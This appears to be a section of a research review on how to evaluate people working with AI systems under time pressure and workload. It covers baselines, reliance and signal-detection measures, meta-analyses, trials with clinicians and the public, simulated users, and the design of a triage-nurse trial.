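In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people were right on 65.3% of pairs before they saw the system's verdict and on 78.9% afterwards, while the system was right on 92.3%. Seeing the verdict improved people's accuracy by 13.6 percentage points, but they remained 13.4 points less accurate than the system because they overruled many of its correct verdicts. A border agency that had used people alone would therefore become much more accurate by combining the two, but one that had used the system alone would lose almost as much accuracy. Complementary performance requires the person and the system together to be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

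The two gains can move in opposite directions when time is short. The table shows both gains in the face-matching results and in the second alien puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, for people who saw the advice first. Puzzle scores are out of 100.

| Task | Person alone | Assisted | AI alone | Gain over the person | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 10 seconds | 67.6 | 79.8 | 92.3 | 12.2 | −12.5 |
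| Faces, 2 seconds | 62.8 | 77.6 | 92.3 | 14.8 | −14.7 |
| Puzzles, no timer | 66 | 77 | 70 | 11 | 7 |
| Puzzles, timer | 51 | 74 | 70 | 23 | 4 |

In both tasks, the gain over the person working alone grew under time pressure. Assisted performance fell, however, so the gain over the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, shrank or became more negative. The change from 7 to 4 in the puzzles is small and comes from comparing different people, so it may be due to chance.

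People working alone should have the same time limit as people working with AI. If an evaluator compared assisted people who had two seconds with unaided people who had ten, the measured gain from AI would be 10.0 points instead of 14.8. The 10.0 figure is useful to a manager who wants to know whether buying the system would make up for giving people less time per case, but it combines the effects of the system and the time pressure.

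### How the baseline changes the decision

In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) made both comparisons using data from two earlier studies, in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI. They scored each reading with a Brier reward, 1 − (p − y)², where p is the clinician's or model's stated probability of disease, and y is 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not. A clinician who said 70% for a patient with the disease would score 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

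| Setting | Readings | Assisted clinician minus clinician alone | Assisted clinician minus model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | 0.0056 | −0.0175 |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | 0.0024 | −0.0143 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | 0.0185 | −0.0246 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | 0.0106 | −0.0157 |
| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | 0.0836 | −0.0206 |
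| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | 0.0713 | −0.0328 |

In all six settings, which covered 8,723 readings, assisted clinicians did better than unaided ones and worse than the model alone. The gain over unaided clinicians was statistically significant in four settings. The model's lead was only 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as its standard errors, although Khosravi and Huo describe it as far larger than them. The six settings come from just two studies, so they are not six independent confirmations.

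The Brier reward is higher the closer a probability is to the truth, even when the diagnosis stays the same. A clinician and a model that put the same patients above 50% make the same diagnoses but can score differently. Some of the model's lead could therefore come from more accurate probabilities that would not change anyone's treatment.

A coding benchmark called CentaurEval gave the opposite order. The AI agent alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and people with the agent passed 31.11%. The agent raised people's pass rate by about 12 points even though it passed almost no tasks by itself. Its designers built the benchmark for collaboration, and Khosravi and Huo had only the overall scores, so the result does not show how common such gains are in ordinary programming.

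The right baseline depends on what the organization could do instead. A hospital deciding whether to give its clinicians the model should compare assisted clinicians with unaided ones, and these results support giving it to them. If the hospital is deciding whether a clinician must read every image, it should compare assisted clinicians with the model alone, which did better on this measure. If the law requires a clinician to decide, the hospital cannot remove clinicians, but it can use the shortfall to estimate how much better they could use the model. Khosravi and Huo also let an organization require a minimum gain over each baseline, since a tiny improvement may not justify paying for both a person and an AI system.

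### Baselines after the system is in use

Once people work with the AI system every day, nobody observes what the person or the AI would have done alone. Khosravi and Huo propose "replays", which repeat a random sample of tasks with only the person or only the AI.

Replays are expensive, so their method predicts the missing result for every task and uses the replays to correct the predictions. Let T be the assisted result, m the predicted result of the person alone, Y that person's actual result, and q the probability of a replay. The estimated gain for a task is T − m if there is no replay, and

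T − m − (Y − m) / q

if there is one. Suppose the assisted person succeeds (T = 1), the predicted chance of success alone is 0.6, and one task in five gets a replay (q = 0.2). Without a replay, the estimate is 0.4. If a replay takes place and the person fails alone (Y = 0), it is 0.4 + 0.6 / 0.2 = 3.4. Over many such tasks, the average is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 3.4 = 1, which is the true gain. A poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

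The TEAM-DESIGN method uses a small pilot to choose the replay probabilities. It replays a task more often when the missing result is hard to predict, and less often when a replay takes more resources. It also puts more resources into whichever of the two comparisons is harder to settle. In simulations where one comparison was much harder, it correctly identified the assisted workflow as better than both alternatives 77.1% of the time, compared with 65.1% for a standard method that does not account for how close each comparison is. When the two comparisons were about equally hard, TEAM-DESIGN did worse than the standard method (39.1% compared with 44.4%).

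A replay can also give a misleading baseline if the original task was done in a rush. An engineer who repeats it alone on a quiet afternoon will probably do better than she would have under the original deadline, which makes the AI's contribution look too small. The replay should have the same time limit and, where possible, the same interruptions.

### Right and wrong advice scored separately

Overall accuracy can hide a large change in how many of the AI's errors people catch. An evaluator can split it into two parts:

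assisted accuracy = P(AI right) × P(final answer right, given AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(final answer right, given AI wrong)

Suppose the airport's system gives the right verdict, "clear" or "search", on 90% of bags. On a quiet morning, the reviewer keeps 95% of the right verdicts and corrects 40% of the wrong ones. In the holiday rush, she keeps 97% of the right ones and corrects 20% of the wrong ones.

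Quiet morning: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895

Holiday rush: 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.893

In the rush, her accuracy hardly changes, but she catches half as many of the system's errors. The system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 bags, and she corrects 40 of them on the quiet morning and 20 in the rush. In the rush she also wrongly overrules fewer of its correct verdicts, 27 instead of 45, which almost makes up the difference.

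In both cases she is slightly less accurate than the system alone. But suppose most of the system's mistakes are missed weapons and most of hers are needless searches, and that leaving a system error uncorrected does five times as much harm as overruling a correct verdict. The harm is then 345 units on the quiet morning, 427 in the rush and 500 with the system alone. By this measure, she improves on the system both times but does clearly worse in the rush.

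The evaluator can also use the split to estimate how the reviewer would score if the system became less accurate. If it were right on only 80% of bags and her habits stayed the same, she would score 84.0% on the quiet morning and 81.6% in the rush. But she would see more mistakes, so she might start checking more.

### Signal detection

The reviewer can correct fewer errors because she gives way to wrong advice more often or because her own judgement has got worse. To separate these causes, an evaluator needs her first answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use a model that gives

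P(final answer right, given AI right) = H + (1 − H) × a

P(final answer right, given AI wrong) = H × (1 − b)

H is the person's accuracy without the system. When the advice contradicts her first answer, a is the share of right advice she accepts and b is the share of wrong advice she accepts. In a yes-or-no task, each wrong verdict she accepts over her own first answer is a negative consultation. The model assumes that she keeps her answer whenever the system agrees with it, and that she is equally accurate on the bags the system gets right and wrong. The second assumption is often too optimistic, since the bags the system gets wrong may also be harder for her.

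Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise, turns a and b into two further measures:

d′ = z(a) − z(b)

c = −[z(a) + z(b)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, d′, measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong, and is 0 if she accepts both equally often. Response bias, c, is negative if she tends to accept advice in general and positive if she tends to reject it.

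In both invented versions of the holiday rush in the table, she keeps 97% of right verdicts and corrects 20% of wrong ones.

| | Right alone | Right advice accepted in disagreements | Wrong advice accepted in disagreements | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet morning | 80% | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| Rush, own judgement unchanged | 80% | 85% | 75% | 0.36 | −0.86 |
| Rush, own judgement worse | 70% | 90% | 71% | 0.72 | −0.92 |

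If her own judgement is unchanged, she has become worse at telling which advice to accept, and an explanation she can check quickly might help. If her own judgement is worse, she may need a longer look at the X-ray.

In experiments, people often reject advice. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When advice contradicted people's own answer, they accepted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.43, meaning people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.63, meaning they were reluctant to accept either.

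Signal detection can also measure performance on the task itself. Hua and colleagues used the area under the curve to measure how well people's confidence ratings separated matching faces from different ones. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. As with accuracy, the system's help improved this measure most when people had only two seconds.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a signal-detection model to show that people may decide better with a less accurate AI system if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose one system is right on 90% of bags but gives no sign of when it is wrong. Another is right on 85%, but it marks a fifth of the bags as uncertain and is right on 93.75% of the rest. If the reviewer judges the uncertain bags herself with 80% accuracy and follows the second system on the others, she is right on 91% of all bags. If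 time pressure lowers her accuracy on the uncertain bags to 70%, she is right on 89% of all bags and would do better following the first system.

A related model, in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026), predicted the accuracy of people and AI together on two sets of images. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.1 percentage points on one set and 2.6 on the other. That is accurate enough to rank very different teams, but a prediction could be off by as much as a team gained from working together. Those gains averaged only 2.1% to 5.8%, depending on how much the two partners differed in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy.

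### The best achievable use of advice

A person can accept an AI's advice as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate this problem from relying on the AI too much or too little overall. They argue against judging each decision only by whether the advice turned out to be right, because a sensible person will sometimes accept advice that was likely to be right but happened to be wrong.

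One method is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the person's answer, the AI's answer and all the information in the case, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. The ideal decision-maker's score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is higher. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most anyone could gain by choosing between the two answers case by case.

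Suppose the reviewer alone is right on 800 of 1,000 bags and the system on 900. They disagree on 260 bags, and the system is right on 180 of these and the reviewer on 80. On ordinary bags, the system is right in 170 of 200 disagreements, but on bags full of cables it is right in only 10 of 60. The ideal decision-maker follows the system on ordinary bags and the reviewer on bags full of cables, which gives 170 and 50 correct decisions. With the 720 bags that both get right, the total is 940, which is 40 more than the baseline of 900.

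One real reviewer always follows the system and gets 900 right. Her loss of 40 is reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often. A second reviewer follows it in 200 of the 260 disagreements, the ideal number, but ignores the type of bag. She gets about 877 right, and her loss of 63 is discrimination loss, which comes from choosing the wrong cases. Showing her where the system fails might fix this, but telling her to trust it either more or less would not.

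Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with AI help and did better than either people or the AI alone. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came instead from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

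In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the people's answers. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to finding complementary performance, and an evaluator could have discovered this before testing any interface.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. The researchers' main method treats the observed answers as if the ideal decision-maker could have known them, which makes the benchmark too high and can exaggerate discrimination loss. They report that a more cautious method, which groups similar cases, led to the same conclusions. The ideal decision-maker also needs no time to think. For a reviewer with six seconds per bag, a fairer benchmark would include only the information a person could take in in that time.

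### Combining independent judgements

An organization can also combine a person's answer with the AI's without showing the person any advice. Berger and colleagues tested a rule in which the person and the AI each judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

In all ten datasets, this rule was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time and so were poor at breaking ties. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI advice tends to improve people's decisions, so the rule outperformed a method that usually helps.

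The overall result again combines opposite effects for right and wrong advice. The rule was about 10 points more accurate than giving advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The rule was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A hospital that keeps clinicians involved mainly to catch the AI's mistakes might still prefer giving advice, even though it was less accurate overall.

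Berger and colleagues simulated the rule by combining answers that people had already given alone, so nobody actually worked as a tiebreaker. A real tiebreaker might behave differently after learning that a colleague and an AI disagreed. The rule also used more labour, since between 22% and 49% of cases in the ten sets needed a second person. A fairer test would give the people who receive advice the same amount of extra help.

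A heavy workload could remove the rule's advantage over the AI alone. If people are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the rule gives the right answer in 92.8% of cases and needs a tiebreaker in 26%. If hurry lowers people's accuracy to 70%, the rule gives the right answer in only 86.8% of cases, which is worse than the AI alone. It also needs a tiebreaker in 34% of cases, which adds work when people have the least time.

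### Accuracy against time

Swaroop and colleagues argue that an evaluation should report accuracy and time together. An evaluator can plot each format for presenting advice as a point, with seconds per case on one axis and accuracy on the other. If one format is faster and more accurate than another, the choice is easy. In their first experiment, people under time pressure who saw the advice first scored 0.72 and took 39 seconds per puzzle, while those who saw a random mixture of formats scored 0.65 and took 44 seconds. A third of the mixed puzzles had no advice, which may explain much of the gap.

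When the more accurate design is slower, the evaluator needs to know how much time avoiding an error is worth. In the second experiment, people who answered before seeing the advice scored 0.02 higher than those who saw it first. Answering first took 3 extra seconds per puzzle without a timer and 14 with one. If the difference in accuracy is real, each full point gained took about two and a half minutes without a timer and nearly 12 minutes with one. With a timer, asking for a first answer would then be worthwhile only if avoiding an error was worth more than 12 minutes. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, so the true times could be much higher or lower.

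Testing each design at a single time limit shows only how people work at that speed. An evaluator can test each design at several time limits and plot the results as a curve. It is better to plot right and wrong advice separately, because a flat curve for overall accuracy could hide a steep fall in the number of errors people catch.

The evaluator should set the time limits in advance and assign them at random, because people spend longer on hard cases. In a study by Levy and colleagues that Swaroop and colleagues summarize, clinicians spent more time on cases with wrong AI recommendations but were still less accurate on them. Someone who plotted accuracy against time for those results could conclude that taking longer causes mistakes.

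### The Offloading Score

Most of these measures require a separate answer for each case. But a developer building a web page with a chatbot makes hundreds of small decisions and may accept, rewrite or discard parts of each reply. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures reliance in this kind of work by estimating how many steps the AI saved.

Software records the person's clicks, keystrokes and screen, and a language model groups them into steps. For each step that involved AI, a model then writes the steps an average person would have taken without it. If the observed work has n steps and the imagined version has m, the score is

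(m − n) / m

Suppose a developer takes 12 steps, three of them with AI, and those three would have taken 11 steps by hand. Without AI, the work would have taken 9 + 11 = 20 steps. Using AI saved 8 steps, so the score is 8 / 20 = 0.40.

The researchers asked 40 freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, in either one hour or four. The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four, a significant difference (p = 0.018). Both groups took about the same number of steps with AI, 17 and 18. Judging by the averages, each AI step replaced roughly eight manual steps in the short sessions and five in the long ones. Developers with one hour also reused the AI's output directly more often, in 25.6% of their labelled interactions compared with 11.9% for those with four hours.

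Other measures did not differ clearly between the groups. The share of code that came from AI was 15.2% with one hour and 5.2% with four (p = 0.072), a difference in the same direction that might have reached significance in a larger sample. Padmakumar and colleagues treat the higher Offloading Score as evidence that their measure works, because earlier research led them to expect more reliance under time pressure. But time pressure does not raise reliance in every experiment, so the higher score only modestly supports the measure.

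The score also depends on imagined steps that nobody took. Human raters found over 85% of a sample of these steps plausible, but an expert might have needed far fewer than the average person. The score also counts simple and difficult steps equally.

A high score means someone relied heavily on AI, which may or may not have been a mistake. The researchers looked for harm by asking the developers ten questions about how their code worked. Those with higher scores understood it slightly less, but the correlation was only −0.145, too weak to distinguish from chance with 40 people. The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out 11 people who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code, but removing people who don't fit a trend usually makes it look stronger. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build, so their heavy use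 may have helped them learn.

### What trust questionnaires add

A trust rating cannot replace any of these measures, because it includes neither the correct answer nor the person's decision. Hua and colleagues cite research in which people who trusted automation more made more accurate decisions with a face-matching system. The same trust could have made them less accurate if the system had been poor.

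Questionnaires are more useful for finding out why people behave as they do, which an evaluator may not be able to tell from their decisions alone. For example, two reviewers may both accept nearly every verdict, one because she thinks the system is almost always right and the other because she has no time to check. The first may need better information about the system, and the second may need more time to check each verdict.

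Specific questions about trust are more useful than general ones. If the evaluator asks the reviewer how many of the system's next 100 verdicts will be right, she can compare the answer with the true number and see whether the reviewer's trust is calibrated. Asking separately about half-empty bags and bags full of cables would show whether the reviewer knows where the system fails. Skitka's students underestimated their aid's accuracy when they answered a question of this kind. A rating from 1 to 7 would not have revealed that error.

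The timing of questions about trust also matters. In research cited by Hua and colleagues, almost half of the people who did not trust the face-matching system at first said afterwards that it had helped them. An evaluator who asks only at the end cannot tell whether trust influenced people's decisions or resulted from them. Asking before the shift and again during the busiest hour would help, as long as the questions are short enough not to add to people's cognitive load.

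## Trials and benchmarks that test people and AI assistants together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) averages the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

### Average results

Across 370 comparisons analyzed by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The differences, measured as Hedges' g, were 0.64 and −0.23 respectively. Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. If that standard deviation were 10 points, people with AI would score about 6.4 points above people alone and 2.3 points below the better of the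 two.

The result depended on the type of task. The g against the better of the two was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, because only about a tenth of the comparisons involved them.

Whether the person or the AI system was better alone mattered more. When people were better, the two together outperformed either one alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with research that used the same design on different tasks, with an equally accurate AI system for each.

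| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, complementary performance should become rarer as models improve, because people will be the stronger partner on fewer tasks. The clinicians in Khosravi and Huo's comparison fit this pattern, since they did better with a model than without it but worse than the model alone.

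Part of the shortfall may come from using the higher of the two individual scores as the baseline. Suppose a person and an AI system are equally accurate in the long run, but a small experiment happens to measure them at 78% and 82%. The two together then have to beat 82%, even though the difference between the scores is due to chance. Averaged over many small experiments, this choice of baseline makes working together look worse than it is.

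The experiments also gave people little chance to find out when the AI system was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the average and finds that most of the studies lacked features that help people learn, such as showing the correct answer after each case. Studies with such feedback had somewhat better results, though the paper calls this finding tentative. Many workplaces do not provide such feedback either, so the average may be a fair guide to how people and AI perform there.

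Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative. The same researchers covered only generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). Newer technology has therefore not removed the shortfall, although, because peer review takes time, many of the experiments must have used models that companies have since replaced.

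Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis, about 9%, included the AI system alone, so its two averages are based on very different amounts of evidence. Gains over people alone were also larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when researchers publish successes more readily than failures.

People and AI did better relative to both baselines when they divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas in 2024 they had made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test, because they made many comparisons and the experiments also differed in other ways.

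AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting numbers. When a model from another company checked the numbers from 30 papers, it found no errors. Because the sample was so small, the agents could still have made errors in up to about one paper in ten.

### Members of the public with medical questions

Testing an AI system alone gives a realistic baseline for a program that reads X-rays, since a hospital can give it the images directly. The baseline is less realistic for a chatbot, because researchers usually give it a complete, well-written question, while a worried patient may not.

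In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what conditions might explain the symptoms and what level of care to seek, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

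When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition more often, in nearly half of cases.

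Information was lost when users described the scenario to the model and again when they used its replies. In about half of a sample of 30 conversations, the user's first message left out part of the scenario. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full text. They often listed several possibilities, and users frequently left the relevant one out of their final answer. This second loss was larger, at roughly 35 percentage points compared with 25 for the first.

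Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Reliance explains only part of this failure. Users who dropped a correct suggestion relied too little on the model, but those who left out a symptom may have received wrong advice as a result. Even perfectly calibrated trust would not have corrected that omission. Experiments that show everyone the same prepared advice cannot detect errors caused by what users leave out.

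The participants were not ill, so they could not notice a symptom missing from the scenario, and they had less reason to ask again. The models are also out of date, and a newer one might ask for the missing details. *SymptomAI* (2026) tested that idea by randomly assigning 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of an AI symptom assessment, some of which were instructed to ask follow-up questions. The trial can show which version works best, but it cannot show whether any of them is better than a search engine because it had no group without AI.

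### Laboratory novices and sleep clinicians

A trial can also measure how access to a model affects people's performance on a task the model could not do alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance in a physical laboratory for eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use language models. METR's trial with software developers similarly compared how fast they worked with and without AI.

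The main outcome was finishing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models finished it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the trial could not rule out that the models cut the chance of finishing to a quarter or more than doubled it. Both groups gave similar ratings of effort and frustration on the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

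Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, compared people, an AI system and both together on the routine clinical task of marking arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings. Eight sleep professionals worked alone, with an AI system that showed only its results, or with one that also explained them. They had the AI's help either from the start or as a check after finishing their own marking.

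The AI alone and the professionals with AI both did significantly better than the professionals alone. AI help also made results more consistent across professionals. When the help came as a later check, adding explanations improved the median accuracy of the marked events by about 30%.

Those comparisons with unaided professionals favour the AI system, because they use the clinical standard on which the researchers trained it. Professionals who followed a different convention would score higher by copying the system, even if their own convention was reasonable. Kraft and colleagues therefore built a second standard from the combined judgements of several scorers. With only eight participants, one or two unusual people could change either result.

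Explanations added time, and so did using the AI for a later check instead of from the start. Most of the professionals preferred help from the start. A sleep laboratory with a long waiting list might choose that faster option, although explanations helped most when the AI was used for a later check.

### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

Trials like these take months and are expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper substitutes. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) picked 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, and gave them to online workers. The workers answered some questions alone and others after a conversation with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They could write whatever they liked to the model and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

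The models' usual benchmark scores did not predict well how people would do with them. When a model had to reply with a single letter, as in many published tests, its accuracy differed from its users' by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the model answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. GPT-4o's lead over the smaller model also shrank, from 25 points when the models worked alone to 9 when people used them from the start, and to 5 when people gave their own answer first.

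Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user copies the question, the model answers and the user submits that answer. Chang and colleagues examined conversations about questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that a user working with it got wrong. In 36% of those conversations, the model gave the right answer but the user did not submit it. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Most of the failures therefore occurred before the user had any correct advice to accept, often because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out a number. In the medical scenarios, more of the failures occurred after the model had replied.

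Conversation sometimes helped too. On questions that GPT-4o almost always got wrong alone, about half of the users who reached the right answer had received it from the model, which suggests that the users' wording helped the model. Among people who answered before consulting the model, a conversation corrected 54% of wrong answers and overturned 10% of right ones. The 10% is an upper limit on how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, since some people may have changed their minds without receiving such advice.

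### Simulated users

Chang and colleagues also used the conversations to train a language model to simulate the user. The model receives a question, writes messages to the assistant and gives an answer. They trained it on 60% of the questions and compared its accuracy with that of real users on each of the remaining questions.

| Method of predicting real users' accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama 3.1 8B |
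|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training improved the simulator a lot, mainly because the untrained version made too few of the mistakes people make. Before training, it predicted real users less well than testing the model alone did. After training, it beat that test clearly for GPT-4o but only slightly for the smaller model. A correlation of 0.63 still leaves about 60% of the variation between questions unexplained. The test questions came from the same subjects as the training questions, so the simulator might do worse on other work.

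Simulated users can make AI agents look better or worse than they do with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks in which a user asks an AI agent for help. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested shopping-related tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated users also represented some groups less accurately than others, especially speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

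An evaluator therefore cannot correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed amount. Bean and colleagues had the same problem when they replaced their human participants with simulated patients. The simulated patients did better than the human participants and did not predict where people would fail.

Simulated users are especially doubtful substitutes for people under pressure. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, emotional states and cognitive biases. They recommend simulations for early screening and real participants for systems close to release. An evaluator could tell a simulator to act rushed, but someone would still have to compare the language model's imitation with the behavior of people who have a real deadline.

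### Scripted teammates

Another substitute tests how the AI system behaves towards a partner. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) presents the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, a set of 240 tasks that place a model in a small team. One teammate follows a script and causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut. The other teammates are language models. Other models classify each message from the tested model, and the script selects the scripted teammate's next line from a fixed set. A program then checks the outcome.

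Each model does every task alone with all the facts, then in a team without problems, then with the difficult teammate. Only tasks it can solve alone count towards its score, so a failure should reflect poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability. Of the 18 models, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 76.6 out of 100 on its default setting and 82.2 with more reasoning. The difficult teammate lowered the models' scores by 20 to 47 points.

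In one group of tasks, as in the medical conversations, a teammate knows the deciding fact but does not realize that it matters, and the model has to ask for it. Gemini 4 Argon passed 94% of these tests and GPT-6 Astra 91%, compared with 24% for Grok 4.7 and 9% for the open model gpt-oss-120b. The best current models may therefore draw out some of the information that Bean and colleagues' participants left out. No model at its default setting passed more than 56% of the tasks in which a teammate who holds a key fact becomes upset and withdraws.

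The script makes the test fair because every model gets the same teammate, but that teammate is easier to deal with than a person. A scripted colleague gives the fact in response to the right question, but a patient may misunderstand the question or close the app after the third one. No person works with the model, so the benchmark does not measure assisted performance, and a high score does not establish that people would do better with that model. Researchers would have to check whether models that score higher also help real users more.

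### Time and workload

None of these studies varied how much time people had or how much work they faced.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Time or workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Yes, with usual sources | Yes | Yes | Not varied |
| Hong and colleagues | Yes, with the internet | No | Yes | Workload rated, not varied |
| Kraft and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Time recorded, not varied |
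| Chang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not varied |
| Wu and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Deadlines in some scripts, not varied |

The meta-analyses cannot show the effects of time pressure or workload. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues coded 11 features of the experiments, including the type of data and whether the AI system gave explanations, but not time pressure or workload. The features they discuss in 2026 do not include either one. Some of the experiments may have had time limits, but their results are averaged together with the rest.

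A manager who applies these averages to a busy office is therefore assuming that load doesn't affect them. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, the gain from working with AI advice, compared with people working alone, was larger with a timer. The gain compared with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone was smaller. A trial without the timer would have understated how much the advice helped rushed people and overstated how much the people added.

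It is unknown whether time pressure raises or lowers the share of users who get the right answer from a conversation with an assistant. Suppose an assistant names the right condition in 70% of unhurried conversations and users adopt it half of the time, so that 35% get the right answer. Rushed users might write shorter messages, so that the assistant names the condition in only 60% of conversations. If they also accept its first suggestion more readily and adopt the right one 65% of the time, 39% get the right answer. If they instead skim the reply and adopt the right one only 40% of the time, 24% do. Bean and colleagues' study provides estimates of both rates for unhurried users, but no trial has yet measured both with people who are short of time.

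## How to design an evaluation that includes users under workload

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI assistant for its triage nurses, who decide which patients arriving at the emergency department need a doctor at once. A nurse questions each patient, measures pulse and blood pressure, and types a short note. The assistant uses the note and the measurements to suggest "see now" or "can wait". On past cases it was right 98% of the time. The nurse has seven and a half minutes per patient in an ordinary hour, when eight arrive, but only four minutes in a busy evening hour, when 15 arrive.

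The hospital can't tell from the 98% figure how well the assistant will work in the evenings, when nurses are in a hurry. Hurried nurses may leave a symptom out of the notes they type, and they may catch fewer of the assistant's errors. To find out, the hospital needs a trial in which nurses work both at a hurried pace and at an unhurried one.

### The decision and the main outcome

The hospital should first write down what it has to decide, because the decision determines which comparisons the trial needs. Here it is choosing whether to switch the assistant on in ordinary hours, on busy evenings, at both times or never. Nobody proposes to let the assistant triage patients without a nurse, so the main comparison is between nurses with the assistant and nurses without it, at both the ordinary and the busy pace.

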